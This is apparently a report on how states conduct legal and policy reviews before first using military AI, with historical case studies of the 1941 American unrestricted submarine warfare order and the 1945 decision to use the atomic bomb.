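# Deliberation and legal review when military AI must be put to first use quickly

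## First-use decisions and the reviews that come before them

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets, guide drones and, in some weapons, find and attack a target without a further human order. Law and policy require many states to check such tools before use, much as they would check a new bomb or a planned air raid. These checks take time, and a state has less of it when it is at war or fears that a rival will deploy such tools first.

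The pressure is often greatest at the first-use decision, when a military decides whether to use a weapon or targeting system in operations for the first time, or to use an existing weapon in a way that was previously forbidden. The second kind of decision can come long after a weapon enters service. For example, a navy may own submarines for decades before it considers letting them sink merchant ships without warning. With software, the change to a new use can happen almost unnoticed. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) gives the example of Project Maven, an American system that began as a tool for analysing video and was turned to targeting by its operators as they experimented with it.

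In nuclear strategy, "first use" means being the first side in a conflict to fire a nuclear weapon. In this report, a country makes a first-use decision when it chooses to fire a weapon it has never fired before, even if it is responding to an attack.

### The weapons review

A new capability should pass three checks before it harms anyone: a weapons review, a policy approval and a strike review, in that order. In the weapons review, a state checks whether its armed forces can lawfully use a new weapon or method of warfare at all. The main legal source for this review is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its employment would, "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international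 rule that applies to that state. Some governments wanted an international body to do these reviews when the protocol was being drafted, but the idea found little support, so each state reviews its own weapons (Goussac and Liivoja 2025, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, Lieber Institute).

Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the protocol. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) puts their number at more than 170 and cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries have a known practice of conducting reviews. The true number may be higher, because the estimate is old and states tend to keep their reviews secret, but most parties probably still do not comply.

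The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but both review new weapons. The United States does so under Pentagon policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Israel praises legal reviews as the best way to keep its means of warfare lawful, but notes that Article 36 does not bind it. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty is arguably customary anyway. Buchan is more doubtful, because few parties can be seen to carry it out and the non-parties known to review weapons do not accept a legal duty to do so. He sees a stronger basis in the customary obligation "to respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. He reads it as requiring a check before a weapon is fielded, but not during the study and development stages, which Article 36 also covers. This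 narrower duty would be enough for a first-use decision, if states accepted it.

Article 36 prescribes no review procedure, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites its own commentary for the view that states must set up an internal one. A standing committee, a single official or even a field commander with a legal adviser can do the review. Buchan doubts that review by a field commander, which might seem convenient for a state in a hurry, would work for complex AI, because the commander may lack the technical knowledge and have no way to reach the engineers who have it. A state that buys a finished product must still make its own determination and cannot simply rely on the seller's.

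The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and leaves aside possible misuse. Reviewers often approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer need not ban this vehicle and can instead approve it with limits on use based on the test results. Those limits then go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. A careful review saves time later because the commander does not have to discover the weapon's weaknesses in combat.

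AI makes legal review harder. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network gives the output it does, so good test results may not hold in places the training data did not cover. Some systems keep learning after testing. An enemy can also try to fool a system, for instance by changing how a school bus looks so that the software takes it for a military transport. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that states now field AI faster than they can test it, and that legal reviews then rest on inadequate information.

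Whether a review is needed also depends on what counts as "new". Buchan would require a fresh review only after a material change. For example, software that defends a state's own networks would need one if engineers altered it to pursue an attacker into the attacker's networks, but a drone made lighter and more fuel-efficient would not. Australia's defence department goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Frequent software updates, such as those to drones in Ukraine, would make this very difficult.

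### The policy approval

A lawful weapon may still be unwise to use. It may be unreliable, provoke retaliation, or reveal a capability that the state would rather keep for a bigger war. Article 36 does not cover these concerns, so someone with political or military authority has to weigh them. Goussac and Liivoja found that in the states that conduct legal reviews, this person receives the legal advice along with technical, operational, strategic, policy or ethical advice. In their view, a finding that the expected use is unlawful should override everything else.

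Policy approval can be permission to develop or field a type of weapon. US Directive 3000.09, for example, has required top Pentagon officials to review certain autonomous weapons. It can also be permission for an operation, given by a president, a minister or a senior commander. In either case the state is largely applying its own rules, and it can loosen them. It may allow a waiver (a formal decision to skip a required review) for reasons such as urgent military need. Article 36 contains no such exception for the states it binds.

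### The strike review

The strike review covers one planned attack and applies three principles of humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks at military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, including through their choice of weapon and method.

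No weapons review can settle these points in advance, because they depend on who is in the building and how useful the building is to the enemy on the day of the strike. A reviewer can assess a missile's accuracy, but only the people planning the strike are in a position to find out whether a family has moved in next door to the command post.

How much an attacker must check depends largely on what is "feasible". One party's declaration on the protocol, reproduced by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), ties this to "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time". A patrol under fire can thus lawfully check less than a planning staff with a week to prepare. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a fast, AI-enabled method, and so shortens the time for checking, cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. It campaigns for a moratorium on AI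 as a basis for targeting, and the wording of the duty does not expressly cover haste that the attacker creates. But the argument is hard to dismiss when the attacker chooses the date of the attack and the number of targets, though it is much weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as with incoming missiles.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

How the three checks apply to AI depends on what the AI does. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system sorts data or proposes targets and leaves the decision to attack with a person. Diplomats concentrated on autonomous weapons for a decade. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research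 institute, dates the debate about other military uses of AI from 2023.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support to the 1970s, when it relied on elaborate decision trees that people built by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. The article explains their appeal through the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making from the American colonel John Boyd. Software can speed up the first three steps by combing through sensor data, assembling a picture of the battlefield and ranking the possible courses of action, while an autonomous weapon also carries out the fourth.

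This changes how an error causes harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may hit it at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard, but a vulnerable one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn an officer into what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". The two kinds of system then differ more in formal design than in effect.

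Legally, however, the difference can decide whether a weapons review happens. An autonomous weapon is plainly a weapon, but software that proposes targets may escape review because Article 36 applies to a "weapon, means or method of warfare" and its drafters defined none of these terms. The software itself injures nobody, since a person makes the decision and a separate weapon does the damage. American policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", and a 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limited a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that draws up target lists would seem to fall outside that definition.

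There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading. Nearly everything in a military headquarters informs targeting in some way. Wood and colleagues show that the label "military AI" covers uses from facial recognition to logistics and routine administration, and Goussac and Liivoja point out that militaries have run software for decades without much worry about its legality. A state that legally reviewed all of this software would have less time to review the systems most likely to get civilians killed.

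Buchan takes the broader view. He relies on a common definition of a "means" of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. In his view, this excludes mapping and navigation software but includes two Israeli systems, Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures as targets, even though officers take the final decision. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, reaches a similar result using four criteria. An item needs review if it poses a challenge to the application of humanitarian law, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) goes further, proposing review of "technologies of warfare" in general. Goussac and Liivoja put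 less emphasis on the label and suggest looking at what the software does and whether international law regulates that function.

The broad reading seems better, because "means" would add nothing to the sentence if it covered only weapons, although Buchan concedes that lawyers used to treat the two as much the same. But the broad reading may not protect many civilians. Assaad and Dorsey, who want stronger reviews, believe that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the trouble lies in the speed and scale at which people use them. A reviewer could try to address this with conditions, as with the machine-gun vehicle, such as a minimum checking time for each proposed target or a daily cap on how many targets the system may propose. Without such conditions, the review would approve the software and leave the manner of its use to the strike review.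 And because neither Israel nor the United States belongs to the protocol, the broad reading of Article 36 would not by itself bind either of them, even if it prevailed.

### Three timescales

"Quickly" means something different for each check. Fielding a system, which means issuing it to units for operational use, has traditionally taken years but now sometimes takes weeks under wartime pressure. The weapons review takes place at this stage, as does any policy approval for the type of weapon, such as the Pentagon's senior review. Britain's Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system, is a recent peacetime example. According to Human Rights Watch, the government announced it in October 2024 and awarded the contract in January 2025, and soldiers tried a prototype in a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. This was a trial and not combat, so the speed doesn't necessarily mean that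 anyone skipped a check, but a review designed for a ten-year aircraft programme would arrive too late. Goussac and Liivoja add that buying AI is often closer to buying a service than a piece of equipment, because the product keeps changing after delivery. A state in this position has to decide beforehand at which points its lawyers will examine the system.

Approving an operation takes days or hours. The second form of policy approval happens at this stage, when a leader authorises a campaign or a class of attacks and sets limits on them. The strike review can also begin here. Staff draw up target lists, study the surroundings of each site and match weapons to targets, often well before anyone gives the order. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection in military doctrine as a multi-stage process in which people narrow a pool of candidates by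 applying operational, legal and other criteria.

A single engagement lasts minutes or seconds, and the last part of the strike review has to fit inside it. Reviewers must check whether the target is still there, whether it still matches its description in the file, and whether civilians have arrived. The British army presented ASGARD as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, which reduces how much of this checking can be done unless the system also makes it faster.

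An autonomous weapon may engage a target without any human check in the seconds beforehand. According to Buchan, Israel's Iron Dome air defence system predicts where an incoming rocket will land, judges when interception is safe and makes the final decision to engage. People therefore have to exercise judgement earlier, when they define what the system may attack and decide where and when to switch it on. Sari argues that for this reason even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not fully automate the selection of targets. The less time an engagement leaves for checking, the more depends on the weapons review and the approval of the operation, but a rush to field the system shortens those too.

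### The arithmetic of review time

For decision support, where a person must look at every proposed target, simple division gives a first idea of how much looking is possible:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes on duty) ÷ targets

In a hypothetical case, a cell of 12 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, has to review 1,000 targets in one day. The reviewers have 8,640 minutes between them, or about 8.6 minutes per target. Spending an hour on each target would take about 83 reviewers. Alternatively, the original 12 could spend an hour on each target and review 144 in the shift.

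The figure of 8.6 minutes is too high in some respects, because it leaves out time spent eating, briefing superiors and waiting for images to load. If these take four hours of each shift, the average drops to 5.8 minutes, and a rule that two people must examine every target would halve that. Software that proposes targets lengthens the list without adding reviewers. It can give reviewers more time per target only if it also takes over some of the checking, and they would then depend on it both to propose targets and to check them.

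A sensible cell would also spend more time on some targets than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets are isolated radar sites and launchers that need three minutes each. The reviewers would then have almost an hour for each of the remaining 100. This works well as long as they sort the easy and hard cases correctly, but a school that an old database lists as a barracks would be classed as easy.

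The most important caveat is that reviewers may have checked planned targets long before the attack. If the same 12 people had worked through the list over 90 days, they would have had about 13 hours per target, and would have needed the minutes on the day of the attack only to confirm that nothing had changed. So a high number of strikes on the first day of a war does not prove that the review was hasty. Judging that requires knowing how many targets were already on the list, when each was last examined, and what new information the reviewers had when they looked again.

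## The American order for unrestricted submarine warfare, December 1941

An order issued within hours may rest on months of earlier work. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare." The order allowed American submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning. The United States had promised by treaty not to do this, and it had gone to war with Germany in 1917 chiefly because German submarines did it.

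The main study of the decision is Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan* (2009). Holwitt, an American submarine officer, argues that Stark completed a decision the navy had been forming since the end of the First World War, and that the navy reached it almost entirely without civilian leaders. The case therefore tests whether peacetime planning can replace a review that nobody has time for in an emergency.

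### The rule

Before submarines existed, warships followed what became known as cruiser rules when dealing with merchant ships. A warship could stop a merchant ship and search it for contraband, meaning cargo useful to the enemy's war. If it found any, it could seize the ship, or even sink it after taking off the people on board. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied the same standard to submarines. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and with land or another ship close by. The London Protocol of 1936 repeated the rule, and Germany acceded to it.

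The rule suited submarines badly. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a magazine review of Holwitt's book, explains that a submarine had few men to spare for boarding parties and was so vulnerable on the surface that a single gun on a merchant ship could threaten it. Yet the treaty protected armed and unarmed merchant ships alike. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a junior officer, predicted in print that navies would ignore the treaty for this reason. Holland's *The US Decision to Conduct Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, another review of the book, reports that Britain and the United States had wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused, and politicians settled on the cruiser rules instead, mostly without naval officers present.

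The American navy could have obeyed the treaty by following its prewar doctrine. Under that doctrine, submarine captains were not to try to stop and search a lone merchant ship, because it might be armed, but they could make surprise attacks on troopships, merchant ships in convoy and merchant ships that were clearly armed. Holwitt thinks these limits would have made a war on Japanese trade almost impossible, since most Japanese merchant ships sailed alone and Japan did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944. The navy therefore had to choose between the treaty and the strategy it had been preparing for decades.

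### The planning before the attack

That strategy was older than the treaty. In 1919 a panel of American submarine officers called Japan the United States' most probable enemy and saw no quicker way to defeat it than to cut its sea communications. By 1941 the navy had spent about thirty years planning a blockade under War Plan Orange, its plan for a war with Japan. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet in 1941, was one of the officers who had earlier favoured a war on Japanese commerce, but national policy at the time ruled out using submarines that way.

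The idea returned in steps during the last year of peace. Under Stark's Plan Dog, which became the national strategy, the United States would hold Japan by economic pressure while it concentrated on Germany. According to HistoryNet's reviewer, War Plan Rainbow 3 in December 1940 let the commanders of the Pacific and Asiatic fleets close "strategical areas" to merchant ships, although they could only capture ships that entered, not sink them. In February 1941, the reviewer adds, Stark answered a pointed inquiry from Hart by telling him to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. This removed the central check in the cruiser rules, which required a captain to find out what a particular ship was and what it carried before acting against it, because the ship's location would now be enough.

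By September 1941 Stark and his chief war planner, Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, had resolved to allow unrestricted submarine warfare as soon as war with Japan broke out, rather than wait for a Japanese violation and present the order as retaliation. In October Turner sent word to Hart, through an officer travelling to the Asiatic Fleet, that permission would come within a week of hostilities beginning. On 27 November Stark told Hart that it would come as soon as they began.

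Some officers did raise the legal problem. The Naval War College concluded that the existing rules for submarines were outdated and impractical, and Holland describes a debate between the college and lawyers over draft instructions for the conduct of war. Holwitt mentions that the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, instead recommended more specific injunctions against unrestricted warfare, which the navy did not adopt. The navy's 1941 instructions kept Article 22, while Stark and Turner prepared to break it.

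The navy had made most of the decision before the attack. Stark and Turner had settled the content of the order by September and its timing by 27 November, and the order then awaited only the outbreak of war. *Weapons Development, War Planning and Policy*, an earlier study by the historian Talbott, also concluded that the navy had decided before Pearl Harbor. According to the legal study *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, Talbott believed that technology drove the policy, whereas Holwitt puts more weight on strategy. But on 6 December this was still an intention within the navy, and no surviving document shows that any civilian leader had approved it.

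### The afternoon of 7 December

The attack began at 7:55 a.m. in Hawaii (American Heritage, *Pearl Harbor*, 2025), which was 1:25 p.m. in Washington. The first general order, the U.S. Navy's *Execute WLP Forty Six Against Japan* (1941), went out in the name of the Secretary of the Navy. In a single line that does not mention merchant ships, it ordered the whole service to carry out its war plan. The dispatch's number, 071930, means 2:30 p.m. in Washington if it follows the navy's usual Greenwich dating. President Franklin Roosevelt wrote on a battle report, Stark's *Memorandum for the President, December 7, 1941*, that he received it at 3:50 p.m. Stark ordered unrestricted warfare at 5:52 p.m.

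Stark met briefly with Roosevelt before sending the order. Holland thinks Stark may have mentioned it then, but says that no evidence shows the two men discussed the policy. Holwitt found no document in which Stark or Turner raised it with Roosevelt or Navy Secretary Frank Knox. HistoryNet's reviewer accepts this but hesitates to rule out a conversation, because Roosevelt followed even small details of navy business and liked to be able to deny knowledge of sensitive matters. That doubt is reasonable, but unrecorded approval from the president would hardly amount to a review, because it would have left no conditions for a commander to follow and no reasons for anyone to examine later.

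Historians also disagree about when Hart issued his order. According to HistoryNet, Holwitt concludes that Hart issued it more than three hours before Stark issued his, while Holland puts it two hours after the first Japanese strike, which would be about two and a half hours before Stark's. HistoryNet's reviewer checked the message form and the Asiatic Fleet's war diary and found that Hart sent his order only after Stark's authorization arrived. This version seems more likely because it rests on the record of the message itself. If Holwitt is right, a fleet commander reversed national policy relying only on a promise that permission was coming.

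Japan had meanwhile used unrestricted submarine warfare too. Within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, one of its submarines sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*. Officials in Washington probably did not know this when they issued their orders, but Holwitt believes the sinking would have justified an American declaration of unrestricted submarine warfare as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act in answer to an enemy's violation. A short delay might have given Stark a better legal argument, but he and Turner had decided months earlier that they did not need one.

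### What the planners left out

The order startled the men who had to carry it out. Dick Voge, who commanded the submarine *Sealion*, wrote that submariners had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war" and had no training for an unrestricted one. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, many welcomed the order anyway. But the first submarine to leave the harbor on a war patrol carried written authorization, which suggests its commanders knew the legal position was doubtful. The navy's judge advocate general, its senior lawyer, never gave the campaign legal sanction. The instructions the navy reissued in April 1944, after more than two years of sinking merchant ships without warning, still required submarines to follow Article 22.

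Nobody set limits on unrestricted submarine warfare. In late 1943 Slade Cutter, captain of the *Seahorse*, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, with no survivors, and found it sickening. He asked Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats in future. Lockwood told him to "let your conscience be your guide." Cutter stopped attacking them, but other captains kept attacking them.

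The worst incident came in January 1943. Dudley Morton, captain of the *Wahoo*, sank a transport called the *Buyo Maru* and ordered his crew to fire on the survivors and their lifeboats, reasoning that any soldier who got ashore might kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. The torpedo attack, the gunfire, drowning and fighting among the survivors killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese. Holwitt calls the shooting a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted warfare. That claim may be too strong, because Morton was unusually eager to kill Japanese soldiers and, as Holwitt concedes, might have fired anyway. But a written rule on survivors would have made it harder for him to treat the shooting as part of his mission, and the submarine command never issued one, even after this incident.

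The navy had not properly tested its main torpedo either, though its admirals had spent a year working out when submarines could fire at merchant ships. To save money and keep the design secret, the Bureau of Ordnance never live-tested the magnetic exploder that was supposed to break a ship's keel. During the war, torpedoes often ran too deep, blew up early or hit a ship without exploding, and crews could not rely on them until October 1943.

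The submarine campaign's early results weaken the argument that the order was too urgent for consultation. American submarines sank only 180 ships by the end of 1942, or about three a week. Prewar doctrine already let them attack troopships and convoys, which were probably the most pressing targets in the first days of a Japanese offensive. Waiting a week for Roosevelt, Knox and the lawyers to consider the order would have let some lone cargo ships through, but probably only a few at that rate.

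### The toll on Japan

With working torpedoes and more aggressive captains, the submarines sank 603 ships in 1944. By the end of the war they had sunk 1,113 merchant ships, totalling 4,779,902 tons, and 201 warships. Japan's merchant fleet shrank from about 6.3 million tons at the start of the war to 700,000 serviceable tons at the end. Of its 122,000 merchant sailors, 27,000 died and 89,000 were wounded or otherwise incapacitated. Submarines accounted for 55 per cent of the Japanese ships sunk, so aircraft and other weapons must have caused some of these casualties. About 16,000 American submariners went to sea, and 3,500 did not return.

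The greatest suffering was on land. Hunger and diseases such as beriberi became the main cause of death among Japanese soldiers overseas, and by the end of the war the authorities in Osaka were recommending that people eat acorns and sawdust. A blockade by surface ships that obeyed the cruiser rules would also have cut off food, so not all of this suffering follows from the breach of Article 22, but such a blockade could not have worked until late in the war. Some experts later argued that the submarine blockade alone would have defeated Japan, without invasions or the atomic bomb. Holwitt thinks this is perhaps an exaggeration, but he has no doubt that the campaign was decisive. It went far beyond the economic holding action in Plan Dog.

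### The submarine charge at Nuremberg

After the war, Allied prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, with waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 London Protocol, according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN, a French history website. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, got the tribunal's permission to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Kranzbühler offered the answers in evidence on 2 July 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Nimitz stated that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

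In a statement quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, Kranzbühler said he wanted to establish that the American navy had in practice read the London rules exactly as the German navy had, which would make the German campaign legal. His argument went beyond complaining that both sides had broken the law.

The judges rejected this reading but upheld only part of the charge. They did not find Dönitz guilty for his attacks on armed British merchant ships, noting, in the text of the judgment on PHDN, that the British Admiralty had drawn such ships into its intelligence network and told them to ram German submarines if possible. They found that he had violated the Protocol by ordering his captains to sink neutral ships without warning inside declared zones and not to carry out its rescue provisions. The defence argued that rescue would endanger the submarine. The judges answered, in the same text,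 that a captain who cannot rescue a merchant crew must let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope." They did not find enough evidence that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, but they censured his orders as ambiguous.

The judges then disregarded these violations when they sentenced him. Their reasons included Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The tribunal did not rule on American conduct, but its reading of the Protocol makes Stark's order hard to justify, at least where unarmed merchant ships were concerned. Holwitt notes that the Protocol is still formally in force, though the historian Samuel Flagg Bemis described it as law "only in the thinnest stratosphere of reality." Nimitz said during the trials that the United States would probably wage unrestricted submarine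 warfare again.

### Planning as a substitute for review

The navy had arguably carried out its review in advance. Stark could not have learned much about Japan's dependence on shipping in one afternoon, but the navy had studied it for over twenty years. Officers had argued about the law, and events later confirmed their strategic judgement. Civilian leaders had also accepted Plan Dog, which in Holwitt's view made unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan necessary.

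However, planning in stages also made the treaty easier to break. The fleets first received the power to close an area, then an assumption about every ship inside it, then a promise of permission to sink those ships, and finally a promise that they would not have to wait. No single step required anyone to decide openly to abandon the treaty. The General Board's advice went unheeded, and the printed instructions remained unchanged, so the lawyers had no new rule to examine. Under the Constitution, ratified treaties are part of the supreme law of the land, and military leaders may recommend policy but not make it. Holwitt believes the campaign was necessary, but still finds it troubling that Stark and his subordinates put into effect a strategy that contradicted the public statements of the president and the State Department.

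The evidence suggests that the planning was a good substitute for a strategic review but a poor one for legal and political approval. The planners had a year to ask Roosevelt for a decision and to write a page on fishing boats and shipwrecked crews, so lack of time does not explain the gaps. They may have feared a leak, which would have embarrassed a president who was publicly condemning German submarine warfare, but Roosevelt and Knox already handled secrets at least as dangerous. Holwitt thinks the United States would sooner or later have waged this kind of war on Japan whatever happened on 7 December. Even if he is right, Roosevelt could have signed a conditional order in November that set limits and settled whether to wait for a Japanese violation, and Stark could still have sent it at 5:52 p.m.

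## The decision to use the atomic bomb, May to August 1945

Several committees discussed the atomic bomb before American crews dropped it, whereas a few naval officers had settled the submarine order of 1941 among themselves. Between late April and early August 1945, scientists, officers and cabinet members considered which cities to bomb, whether to warn Japan and what to tell the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about whether anyone decided then to use the bomb, or whether President Harry Truman let plans go ahead that others had made before he took office.

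*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects 77 documents on the decision to use the bomb, with notes on how historians have read them. Burr compiled it for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

### What Truman inherited

Truman became president on 12 April, when Franklin Roosevelt died. On 25 April he had his first full briefing on the bomb, from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build it. Groves brought a 23-page report, in which he expected the first weapon to be ready around 1 August and wrote that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." Stimson brought three pages on the bomb's long-term dangers, including the possible destruction of modern civilization. Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the meeting lasted no more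 than 45 minutes, and doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new information in that time. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers.

Neither man appears to have asked Truman whether he wanted to use the bomb. The army historian Louis Morton notes in *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* (Center of Military History, 1957) that the two-billion-dollar project had one purpose, to produce a usable weapon. He adds that strategic planners had left it out of their deliberations because only a handful of senior people knew about it.

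### The Target Committee

Groves set up the Target Committee in the spring of 1945 to advise on how to use the bomb. It met in late April, on 10 and 11 May at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists were designing the weapon, and on 28 May at the Pentagon. According to Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015), the committee's main question was which of the Japanese cities still standing would best demonstrate the bomb's power.

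Nobody asked the committee whether to use the bomb, or whether to use it on a city. Malloy finds in *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’* that early discussions in Washington had concerned a military target. The assumption that the target would be a city apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, largely because of technical worries about delivering the bomb and making it work.

The minutes of the May meeting, in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945), show how such worries shaped the choice. Four officers and eight scientists attended the first day. They wanted important targets that lay in an urban area more than three miles across, could be damaged effectively by blast, and were unlikely to be attacked by ordinary bombers before August. The last condition was hard to meet because, according to the US Department of Energy, the Twentieth Air Force planned to eliminate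 every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946.

The committee's first choice of target was Kyoto, a city of a million inhabitants. The members thought its people would better appreciate the significance of the weapon because the city was an intellectual centre. Hiroshima, the second choice, contained an army depot and a port, and the nearby hills would probably focus the blast.

One agenda item dealt with "military" objectives, a word the minutes put in quotation marks. The minutes record in one sentence that the members agreed any small, strictly military target should lie inside a much larger area exposed to blast, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted. Their advice on radiation concerned the safety of American aircraft. They also considered sending bombers to start fires the next day, because the explosion would probably have paralysed the city's firefighters.

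The members evidently thought their task included recommending the destruction of a city of a million people, but they recognized a limit to their authority. When someone raised the possibility of bombing the emperor's palace in Tokyo, they declined to recommend it and left the matter to "authorities on military policy."

### The Interim Committee

Stimson created the Interim Committee in May, with Truman's approval, and presided over its main discussion of the bomb's use. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research; Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy; and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised it: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

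The committee's official function, as quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, was to study "the whole problem of temporary war controls and later publicity" and to make recommendations on postwar research, controls and legislation. This wording did not clearly cover whether to use the bomb. The committee met eight times between 9 May and 19 July, according to documents listed in the Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*, and made its recommendations on use at three of those meetings.

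Some of the people involved were uneasy. On 29 May General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, warned of the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such force." Two days later he attended the committee's longest discussion of the bomb. The meeting lasted a little over five hours and also covered future weapons, secrecy, cooperation with other powers and what to do about "undesirable scientists." The members wanted the greatest possible psychological effect and agreed that the most desirable target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses." Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein regards this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the houses would contain women and children.

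On 1 June, according to the log quoted in Wikipedia's *Interim Committee*, the committee agreed to Byrnes's proposal that the military use the bomb as soon as possible, without prior warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The members also recognized that the final selection of the target was "essentially a military decision." This left a gap between the two committees, because Groves's group chose cities without asking whether the bomb should fall on one, and Stimson's group described a factory and left the choice of city to the military. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice.

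Under the Quebec agreement, Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third country. The British representative gave his government's consent on 4 July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The Interim Committee had already recommended revoking the consent requirement.

### A demonstration or a warning

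The idea of demonstrating the bomb came up over lunch on 31 May, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The minutes show a one-hour break, so the discussion was probably short. According to the Department of Energy history, the objections were that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration might lose the shock of a surprise attack. The worries about prisoners and interception applied equally to a warning that named the city.

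Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, tried to reopen the question. A committee under the physicist James Franck opposed a surprise attack and recommended a demonstration in the desert or on a barren island. The committee warned that international control would be harder if the bomb was first used as a weapon, and that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the bomb's existence became known. Compton, who directed the laboratory, sent the committee's report to Stimson on 12 June. He raised doubts about its recommendations but urged Stimson to study it.

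The Scientific Panel replied to Stimson on 16 June, four days later. It had been asked only to "comment on the initial use of the new weapon," according to Atomic Archive's text of the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). The panel wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but it favoured early military use and could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. It had no authority over surrender terms or the invasion plan, which other officials were then debating.

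The panel was also a poor substitute for an independent check. Compton had already expressed doubts about the Franck Report when he forwarded it, and Oppenheimer had presented the agenda at the Target Committee's May meeting. Both men were reviewing a plan they had helped to make, although there was good reason to consult them because they knew far more about the bomb than an outsider could have learned in a few days.

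Bard had second thoughts and proposed on 27 June that Japan get a "preliminary warning," so that the United States would keep its standing as a humanitarian nation. On 17 July the physicist Leo Szilard and about 68 other project scientists completed a petition to Truman. They warned of an arms race and asked him to publish detailed surrender terms, but did not explicitly reject military use. Truman had already left for the Allied conference at Potsdam, in Germany, and never saw the petition.

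Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, suggests that the bomb's history may be useful to people developing AI, synthetic biology or nanotechnology, because the scientists who pursued the bomb also knew in advance how large its consequences might be. The Franck Report supports this account of what the scientists knew, although those who wrote it could not make officials answer it.

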